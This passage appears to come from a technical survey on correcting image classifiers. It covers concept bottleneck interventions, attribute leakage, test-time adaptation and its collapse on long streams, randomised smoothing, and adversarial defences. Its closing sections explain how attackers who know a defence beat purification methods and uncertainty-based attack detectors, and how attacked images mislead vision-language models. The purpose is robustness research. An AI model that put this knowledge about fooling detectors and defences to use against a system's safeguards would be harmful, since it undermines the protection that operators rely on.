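Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average loss before an intervention minus the average loss after it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(\hat c),\,y)-\ell(f(c'),\,y)\,\big]$$

Intervenability is an average over both the images and the corrections that a particular strategy would make. For the sparrow photograph alone, it is 0.66 if the person always checks the chest and 0.35 if the person checks one attribute at random. An intervenability figure therefore means little without the strategy and the number of corrections. It is negative when corrections do more harm than good.

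The same measure applies to ordinary networks, which have no attribute layer. Laguna and colleagues make them correctable in three steps:

1. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the attributes from the activations $z$ (the internal values) of one layer. This takes a small set of images with attribute labels.
2. When a person supplies corrected attributes $c'$, search for new activations $z'$ from which the probe $q$ reads those attributes, while staying close to the old ones. The search minimises $\lambda\,\ell_c(q(z'),c') + d(z,z')$, where $\ell_c$ is the loss on the attributes, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.
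3. Run the rest of the network on $z'$.

For example, take a layer with two activations, $z = (1, -1)$, and a probe that computes the logit for "fluid in the lungs" as $3z_1 + 4z_2$. The logit is −1, a probability of 27%. A doctor sees fluid, so the system sets a target logit of 2, a probability of 88%. The shortest edit that reaches this target moves the activations in the direction of the probe's weight vector, to $(1.36, -0.52)$.

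Whether this edit changes the diagnosis depends on the rest of the network. If the next layer computes the class logit as $z_1 + z_2$, the logit rises from 0 to 0.84. If it computes $4z_1 - 3z_2$, the logit stays at 7, because the edit is at right angles to those weights. So a probe can detect an attribute that the classifier doesn't use, in which case correcting the attribute has no effect on the diagnosis.

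Something like this seems to have happened with chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues trained ordinary networks to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and used specific findings from the radiologists' reports as attributes. Correcting these attributes didn't improve the predictions. They then retrained the later layers to predict the right class from edited activations, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged. After this fine-tuning, corrections helped more than they did in a concept bottleneck model.

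Without any corrections, the fine-tuned network was also better at distinguishing X-rays with findings from those without. Its AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.789 before fine-tuning and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. On simulated data, fine-tuning still worked with only 0.5% of the original attribute-labelled set.

The X-ray task is convenient for corrections because whether an X-ray shows any finding follows almost directly from a list of findings. A doctor who had corrected the whole list would hardly need the model. Laguna and colleagues justify correcting attributes instead of labels by saying that the link between the two is often complex and unknown to the user. A diagnosis that depends less obviously on the findings would have tested that claim better.

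### Information that leaks through the attributes

Leakage occurs when an attribute's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. A predictor for the attribute "striped" might output 0.25 for a plain-chested bird in a meadow and 0.30 for one in a marsh. A person would read both values as "not striped", but the class predictor can use the difference to infer the habitat. If the person then sets the value to 1, the model also loses the habitat information.

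Training both parts together encourages leakage. The usual objective is the class loss plus $\alpha$ times the attribute loss, so a leak is worthwhile whenever it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. Results on CUB in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation:

| Training of the two parts | Values passed to the class predictor | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy |
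|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 or 1 | 95.6% | 64.4% |
| Joint | 0 or 1 | 95.6% | 65.0% |
| Separate | graded | 95.6% | 63.9% |
| Joint | graded | 95.6% | 70.8% |

All four models recognised the attributes equally well, so the last model's advantage of about six points didn't come from getting more attributes right. Part of the advantage may be legitimate, since a graded value can reflect real doubt about an attribute, but leakage would produce the same pattern. An ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 91.9%.

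High class accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attributes represent the concepts they are named after. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, with enough attributes, a linear class predictor can do well even if each "attribute" is a random mixture of the network's features. For example, if a network has 2,048 features, 2,048 random mixtures are normally enough to recover them exactly.

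Attributes can also leak information about one another, which leads the class predictor to rely on irrelevant ones. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear class predictor for small photographs counted "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog. In another linear predictor, for satellite images, "streetlights and road signs" raised the probability of "sea or lake". A person who correctly confirmed the streetlights would have pushed that model towards the wrong class.

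They blame the linear formula, because correlated attributes can compensate for its poor fit. Their class predictor instead adds up one curve per attribute, and each curve can rise steeply where its attribute becomes recognisable. To test this predictor, they added irrelevant attributes made from the relevant ones plus noise. With about five attributes per class on CUB, the linear predictor selected 72% of the irrelevant attributes and the new one selected 24%. On ImageNet, the figures were 72% and 3.8%. The new predictor was more accurate on ImageNet (60.5% against 41.2%) but less accurate on CUB (40.4% against 44.1%), which has only about 30 training images per species.

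Galliamov and colleagues change the training objective instead. They maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The attributes $C$ should reveal a lot about the class $Y$ and agree with the network's features $Z$, but reveal as little as possible about the image $X$ beyond that. On CUB, this raised the class accuracy of the joint model with graded values from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, a smaller dataset of objects and animals, it raised accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. They write that their models consistently outperform the originals, but on a dataset of animals several differences were close to zero and some were negative. They also report less leakage and more effective corrections, which matter more here than accuracy.

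When the list of attributes is incomplete, removing all leakage deprives the class predictor of information it needs. Laguna and colleagues simulated this case and found that ordinary networks did better than concept bottleneck models. Corrections even harmed a third design, in which the bottleneck was added to an already trained network.

### Corrections after a distribution shift

A person's corrections would help most on unfamiliar images, where the attribute predictor makes more mistakes, but leakage can make them ineffective there. In the plain model, a correction overwrites any information that leaked through that attribute. Concept embedding models, a more accurate variant, represent each attribute by two vectors computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right vector, but that vector still carries leaked information.

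In the sparrow example, correcting all three attributes gives a score of 3 and a probability of 95% for "Savannah". If leaked information about an unfamiliar habitat lowers the score by 4, the probability falls to 27%, and the model gives the wrong label even though every attribute is correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this problem "leakage poisoning" in 2025.

### Corrections that create unfamiliar combinations

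When attributes depend on one another, a correction can also easily produce a combination of values that was absent from the class predictor's training data. *TRACE*, a model for brain tumours by Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), compares two scans of the same patient using attributes such as the tumour's volume on each scan and the percentage change. If the volumes are 10 and 12 cubic centimetres, the change is 20%, which counts as stable. If a doctor corrects the second volume to 15, the change becomes 50%, which is above the 40% clinical threshold for progression. A model that treated the three attributes as independent would leave the change at 20%.

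*TRACE* predicts only the basic measurements from the scans and calculates the rest by fixed rules, so correcting a measurement updates everything calculated from it. Tarek and colleagues report that corrections can improve its predictions, though they call the model exploratory. It isn't accurate yet, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averaging only 0.48 over the four possible outcomes. Tarek and colleagues also prove that the final classifier receives no image information outside the attributes, but this holds for any strict bottleneck, and the exact value of a predicted volume can still carry leaked information.

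Limiting the size of the edit helps when the rules that link attributes are unknown, as they are for most photographs. Shi and colleagues found that stronger edits turned many more correct predictions into wrong ones than the mild edits described above. Laguna and colleagues also limit the edit's size, using a distance term, and their fine-tuning trains the class predictor on edited values.

### Are concept bottleneck models more robust?

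Earlier studies disagreed about whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the answer depends on what changes in the image. The researchers altered pictures using an image generator with its own attribute layer. They either added noise to the generator's input, which changed the picture gradually, or switched some of its attributes, which changed named features of the bird or object. They counted how often each classifier's label changed.

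On generated bird images, the bottleneck model's labels changed more often than an ordinary network's at every strength of both alterations. Only the difference for switching five attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a simpler task with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Under deliberate attacks on the bird images, the bottleneck model did better than the ordinary network when the attacker altered the generator's input, but worse when the attacker altered the attributes.

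Zhang and colleagues count every change of label as instability. This is a weakness in the measure, especially for switched attributes, because a bird with five attributes switched may really look like another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. They tested only generated pictures and only bottlenecks added to finished networks. Their results give an operator no reason to expect extra robustness from a bottleneck model, but they don't show that such models are fragile in general.

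### Do people make good use of corrections?

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models with 705 people in two studies. Participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent in one study and distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows in the other. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

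| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Label and attributes that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the attributes did significantly better than people without help. But the three kinds of help didn't differ significantly from one another, so being able to correct attributes added little on average.

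Participants classifying sparrows aimed their corrections well, changing 33% of the attributes the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one attribute, and 79% when they had changed none. With emails, where attributes such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, corrections made no significant difference.

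About a third of the people who could correct attributes never did so. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, just significantly better than the 79% among people who saw only the label. This comparison favours corrections, because the people who made them may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding participants who made no corrections made no difference with emails. This is weak evidence, because care would help less with emails, whose attributes are vague.

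The sparrow test was also easier than real use. The researchers chose photographs in which all six attributes were clearly visible and checked the attribute labels by hand. Correcting a model with 112 attributes, some of them hidden, would take users much more effort.

People can also correct too much. In PointPrompt, the study from the first section, extra clicks often made a model's outlines of objects worse. An interface that kept the earlier outlines would at least let people return to the best one.

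### Removing a visual cue inside the network

Sometimes a classifier errs by relying on something irrelevant, such as the water behind a land bird, rather than by getting an attribute wrong. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how deep in a network an edit can still remove such a cue. They ran each network on a picture with the cue and on a matching picture without it. They then replaced the activations at the cue's position, one layer at a time, with those from the second picture.

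Let $z$ be the logit of the predicted class for the original picture, $z_{\text{without}}$ the logit for the picture without the cue, and $z_l$ the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. The share of the cue's influence that the replacement removes is

$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{without}}}$$

If the logit is 5 with the water and 3 without it, an early replacement that lowers the logit to 3.2 removes 90% of the water's influence, while a late one that lowers it to 4.8 removes 10%.

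In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, this share fell to a low level at some layer and stayed there, which Wang and Lu call "lock-in". Lock-in typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The paper's subtitle states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The cue is present in the picture, and "removed" refers to replacing the activations at its original position inside the network. By the later layers, information about the cue has spread to other positions, so this replacement no longer removes it.

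Their correction method, Evidence Reset, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. For each image, one small network selects either a layer before lock-in or no change. A second network fills in the activations at the cue's position from the surrounding ones. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group of images, averaged over two classifiers. UrbanCars has misleading backgrounds, like the Waterbirds dataset described earlier, and also misleading objects beside the cars.

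| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at the same layer for every image | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, from 96.8% for the ordinary network to 96.3%. Removing the cue from the picture worked less well, perhaps because the edited pictures looked unlike the training images. Resetting alone produced most of the gain over the ordinary network, and choosing the layer for each image added 2.4 and 3.4 points.

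Evidence Reset needs a mask that marks the cue in every new image. On Waterbirds, the mask came from the bird outlines supplied with the dataset. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 68.9% on UrbanCars without a mask, though it needs group labels during training. Evidence Reset may still be useful to an operator who can't retrain the classifier, but only for a cue that somebody has already identified and can locate in each image.

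## Automatic corrections and deliberate attacks

Most classifiers run with nobody available to correct an attribute or mark a misleading cue, so several methods change the image, the prediction or the network automatically. Updating the network can recover much of the accuracy lost to fog or noise, but repeated updates can ruin the classifier over time. Defences against deliberate attacks have often proved much weaker than their designers claimed.

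### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation runs the network on several slightly altered copies of an image and averages the probabilities. Suppose the classifier sees a stop sign in fog and assigns 45% to "stop" and 55% to "yield". On four copies, each shifted or cropped by a few pixels, "stop" gets 70%, 65%, 60% and 40%. The average for "stop" over the original and the four copies is 56%, so the label changes from "yield" to "stop".

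Averaging a classifier's predictions over altered copies of an image helps when a mistake depends on details that differ between the copies. If fog hides the word on a sign, averaging won't help, because the word is hidden in every copy. The alterations must also preserve the correct label, which rules out mirroring for signs such as "no left turn".

*MEMO* also adjusts the network to lower the entropy of the prediction averaged over the copies of the image, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains. That entropy is the sum of the individual predictions' mean entropy and their disagreement, so lowering it pushes the predictions towards confident agreement on one label, whether or not that label is correct.

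### Tent

Methods that change the network during use, without labels, are known as test-time adaptation. The most influential comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It changes only the normalisation layers, which many networks use to keep their internal values on a common scale. For each feature, such a layer computes

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-m}{s}+\beta$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. Tent makes two changes:

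1. It replaces $m$ and $s$ with the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images.
2. It computes the average entropy of the predictions on the batch and moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it. These make up less than 1% of the network's weights. The step affects only later batches.

The first change can undo a simple shift completely. Suppose a feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear images, so the layer turns a value of 8 into (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If fog halves every value and adds 1, the 8 becomes 5, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation becomes 1. The layer then outputs (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 with the old statistics, but (5 − 3)/1 = 2 with the new ones, the same as in clear weather.

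On ImageNet-C, Tent had an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the statistics alone and 47.4% for the best robust training method in the comparison. On smaller images, updating the statistics accounts for most of the gain. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-10 images. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, and updating the statistics alone raised it by 12.2. Each method they tested lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original network already classified at least 90% of images correctly.

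### How lower entropy can produce more mistakes

Entropy measures doubt, and the network can remove doubt without becoming more accurate. With two classes, let $z$ be the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "yield", and $p$ the probability of "stop". The entropy changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore moves $z$ further from zero in the direction it already points. At equal confidence, the push is the same whether the predicted label is right or wrong.

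Because the images share the adjusted weights, this can also make right labels wrong. Suppose two stop signs have a $z$ of 1.5 and two yield signs a $z$ of −1.5. Fog adds 1 to each, giving 2.5 and −0.5, so all four labels are still right. Suppose also that the adaptation tunes only one number, which it adds to every $z$. By the formula, each stop sign pushes this number up with a strength of 0.175, and each yield sign pushes it down with a strength of 0.118. The number rises until the yield signs' $z$ passes zero and their labels change to "stop". From then on, all four images push the number up, and the entropy approaches zero even though half the labels are wrong.

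Real networks have more weights to adjust, but they end up in a similar state, assigning nearly every image to a few classes. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent part of this problem by using batches, because the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial minimum in which the most likely class gets all the probability. On a difficult shift, from training on handwritten digits to reading photographed house numbers, they found that Tent still raised the network's error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

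One remedy is to learn only from low-entropy predictions. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) cites a finding that adapting to high-entropy images can hurt performance. But confident mistakes also pass this filter. For example, a deer sign labelled "hump" with a confidence of 0.99 would still be used to adjust the network.

### Long streams and resets

Early tests were too short to reveal the damage. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images in which one corruption gradually fades into another. They tested seven methods that learn from the network's own outputs. Six became less accurate than the unadapted network on at least two of the three difficulty levels. The table shows ResNet-50's percentage accuracy with some of these methods. ETA is Tent with filters that remove uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty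 for moving away from the original weights.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Replacing only the statistics did not cause a collapse, because the layer recomputes them for each batch and errors can't build up. RDumb uses ETA's loss but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, and this simple method beat every other. EATA, the one exception to the collapse, still scored lower than the unadapted model when Press and colleagues used a transformer instead of ResNet-50 (38.5% against 42.0% on the medium streams).

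Test length also explains the apparent contradiction with Guha Majumdar and Saha, who saw no collapse in Tent on a stream of only 256 batches. ETA also looked stable, with an accuracy of 43.8%, on a stream a tenth as long as those of Press and colleagues.

Another common safeguard uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's labels, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. At each step, the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the student. After 5,000 steps, the teacher's original weights make up only 0.7% of the average, so the student's errors have reached the teacher and its labels get worse.

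*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging only delays the collapse. With one type of loss, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 27.3% on a single pass but 7.9% when the sequence was repeated 20 times, below the unadapted network's 18.0%. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy was 28.8% on the single pass and 31.3% with the 20 repetitions. A slowly changing teacher can do better for a while, so the best setting depends on how long the network will run, which an operator may not know.

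Resets also discard useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the network only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. They restore the layers nearest the output first, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and restore more layers when the concentration is higher. On the hardest streams, ROID, a recent adaptation method, reached 22.2% accuracy with this approach, 15.4% with resets at fixed intervals and 12.5% with no resets. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets the network when it detects drift, and reports a gain of 2 to 3 points over resets at fixed intervals on the medium streams.

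Predictions can concentrate on one class even when the network hasn't collapsed, since a car may pass ten speed-limit signs in a row. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid this ambiguity by storing one image for each predicted class and periodically reclassifying the stored images. If a classifier trained on fourteen signs now labels nine of its fourteen stored images "stop", the network has changed, regardless of which signs the car is passing. Their method also works on one image at a time, where batch statistics are unreliable. On foggy ImageNet pictures, recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while theirs never collapsed.

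When Lim and colleagues reran earlier work, even three recent methods, published between 2023 and 2025, were less accurate than the unadapted network on all three difficulty levels. *Ramen* (2026) finds that most methods do noticeably worse when images with several kinds of shift arrive together, because an update that suits one kind may not suit another.

The best methods of 2026 therefore remain more accurate than the unadapted network on long tests, mainly because they keep returning to its weights. Most of these tests use artificial corruptions of familiar classes, so they don't show how a steady supply of deer signs would affect an adapting network. Adaptation also undermines the scores that an operator uses to decide when to withhold labels. Tent raises confidence by design, so a threshold, temperature or prediction set calibrated on the original network may no longer be valid for the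 adapted one.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far deal with accidental changes. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against the worst change an attacker could make, up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of the image, classify each one and return the most common label. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the commonest label has probability $p_A$ among the noisy copies and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

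$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 for "stop" and 0.1 for "yield", the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. Altering the image by a distance $d$ shifts all its noisy copies by $d$. In the worst case, with two classes, this lowers the probability of "stop" to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which falls to one half when $d$ is 0.64. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

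The system can only estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of copies, so it uses a lower bound. Even if the classifier labels all 100 copies "stop", the bound at 99.9% certainty is 0.933 and the certified radius is 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is about 1.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images.

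Smoothing also reduces accuracy, as the table for ResNet-50 on ImageNet shows. Without smoothing, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of the images right.

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Right | Right and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These networks had also been trained on noisy images. A network trained without noise would usually do badly on images this noisy, so smoothing is hard to add to a classifier after training.

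The certificate covers only changes whose total length is below the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 has a length of 1, which already exceeds a radius of 0.64. Fog, a rotation or a sticker on the sign normally far exceeds the radius. Like Kalita and Singh's stability certificate, this one doesn't show that the label is right.

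The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system gives an answer. An attacker who can't change the majority label may still bring the vote close to a tie, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the system will then often abstain. If every abstention goes to a person, the attacker can take up all of that person's working time.

Formal verification instead analyses the network directly. In one version, a program works through the network layer by layer, calculating upper and lower limits on every internal value for all permitted changes to the image. If the lower limit on the logit for "stop" is above the upper limit for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label. The limits are often too loose to prove anything, and exact calculations become impractical for large networks. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) recommends reserving certification for safety-critical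 or security-critical uses because it takes so much computation. The paper also shows why small changes matter: turning one pixel of a dashboard picture green changed the label from a red traffic light to a green one.

### Purification and its re-evaluation

Purification tries to remove an attack before the classifier sees the image. One approach uses a generative model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like to change the input step by step into a more typical picture. This is meant to remove the attacker's pattern and keep the object, but it may also remove an unfamiliar object. For example, a model that had learned only the fourteen listed signs might turn the deer into a hump.

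In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defences that purify the image or adapt the network during inference. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system, including the defence. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the nine on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for the defence that corrects internal values.

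| Defence | Claimed | Re-evaluated | Same network without the defence | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification by a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purification that also uses other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Purification with a hand-written objective | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Correction of internal values | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
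| Additional self-stabilising layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |

All nine defences were less robust than claimed, by 5 to 52 percentage points. Four of them made an already robust network weaker. The generative purifier made an unprotected network more robust, but still far less robust than networks with good adversarial training, and the purifier took 176 times as long. The study covers defences published by early 2022, so it doesn't settle how well newer generative models can purify images.

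The original tests overestimated robustness partly because the defences made standard attacks harder to run. Optimisation during inference can hide the gradients that these attacks use, and random steps make each result noisy. An attack designed with the defence in mind can account for both. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack may exist, and this applies to the re-evaluated figures too.

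### Uncertainty scores as attack detectors

The same reasoning applies to any score that flags attacks. An attacker who knows the score has to find an image that the classifier mislabels and the score doesn't flag. Kalita and Singh's stability check made such images much harder to find with the attack they tried, but the history of test-time defences suggests that a more determined attacker could do better.

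Confidence, distances between features, gradient sizes and heatmaps all come from the same network, and an attacker can account for them while searching for an image that fools it. A high AUROC for separating old attacks from clean images doesn't show how well a detector works against such an attacker. An operator can use these scores to catch accidents and careless attacks, but shouldn't rely on them against someone who knows the system.

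### More computation at inference

Vision-language models can spend more computation by writing out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less against attacked images, where the share of successful attacks fell only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, October 2025) proposed that this is because extra computation helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked image.

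They tested this on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a range of models. The first three models in the table chose among 30 labels, and the two larger ones chose among 1,000. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent, without and with written reasoning.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
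| FARE-LLaVA | light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | extensive | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

On attacked images, only the two models with adversarial training gained significantly from reasoning. This comparison alone is fairly weak evidence because the gains differ by only a few pictures. Out of 200 pictures, LLaVA's nonsignificant gain of 6.5 points is 13 pictures, and FARE-LLaVA's significant gain of 9.5 points is 19.

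A second experiment supports the explanation better. This time McDonald and colleagues computed the attacks for each model, and they added computation by repeating an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the number of search steps an attack needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA. When they allowed only smaller changes to the image, the number also rose for FARE-LLaVA, from 18.8 to 27.2.

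In the reasoning model InternVL 3.5, they then adversarially trained only the part that converts images into features. After this training, thousands of additional tokens of reasoning significantly improved the model's performance on attacked images. The extra reasoning had not helped significantly before, because it can't restore evidence that the features have lost. In one example, an attacked picture of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the modified model's reasoning. It came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which described the snout as absent and ended with a wrong answer.

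Adversarial training made the models more robust but worse on clean images, where the robust Delta2-LLaVA reached 72.5% with reasoning and the ordinary LLaVA reached 82.0%. McDonald and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for every model, and see it as most relevant where security is the main concern.
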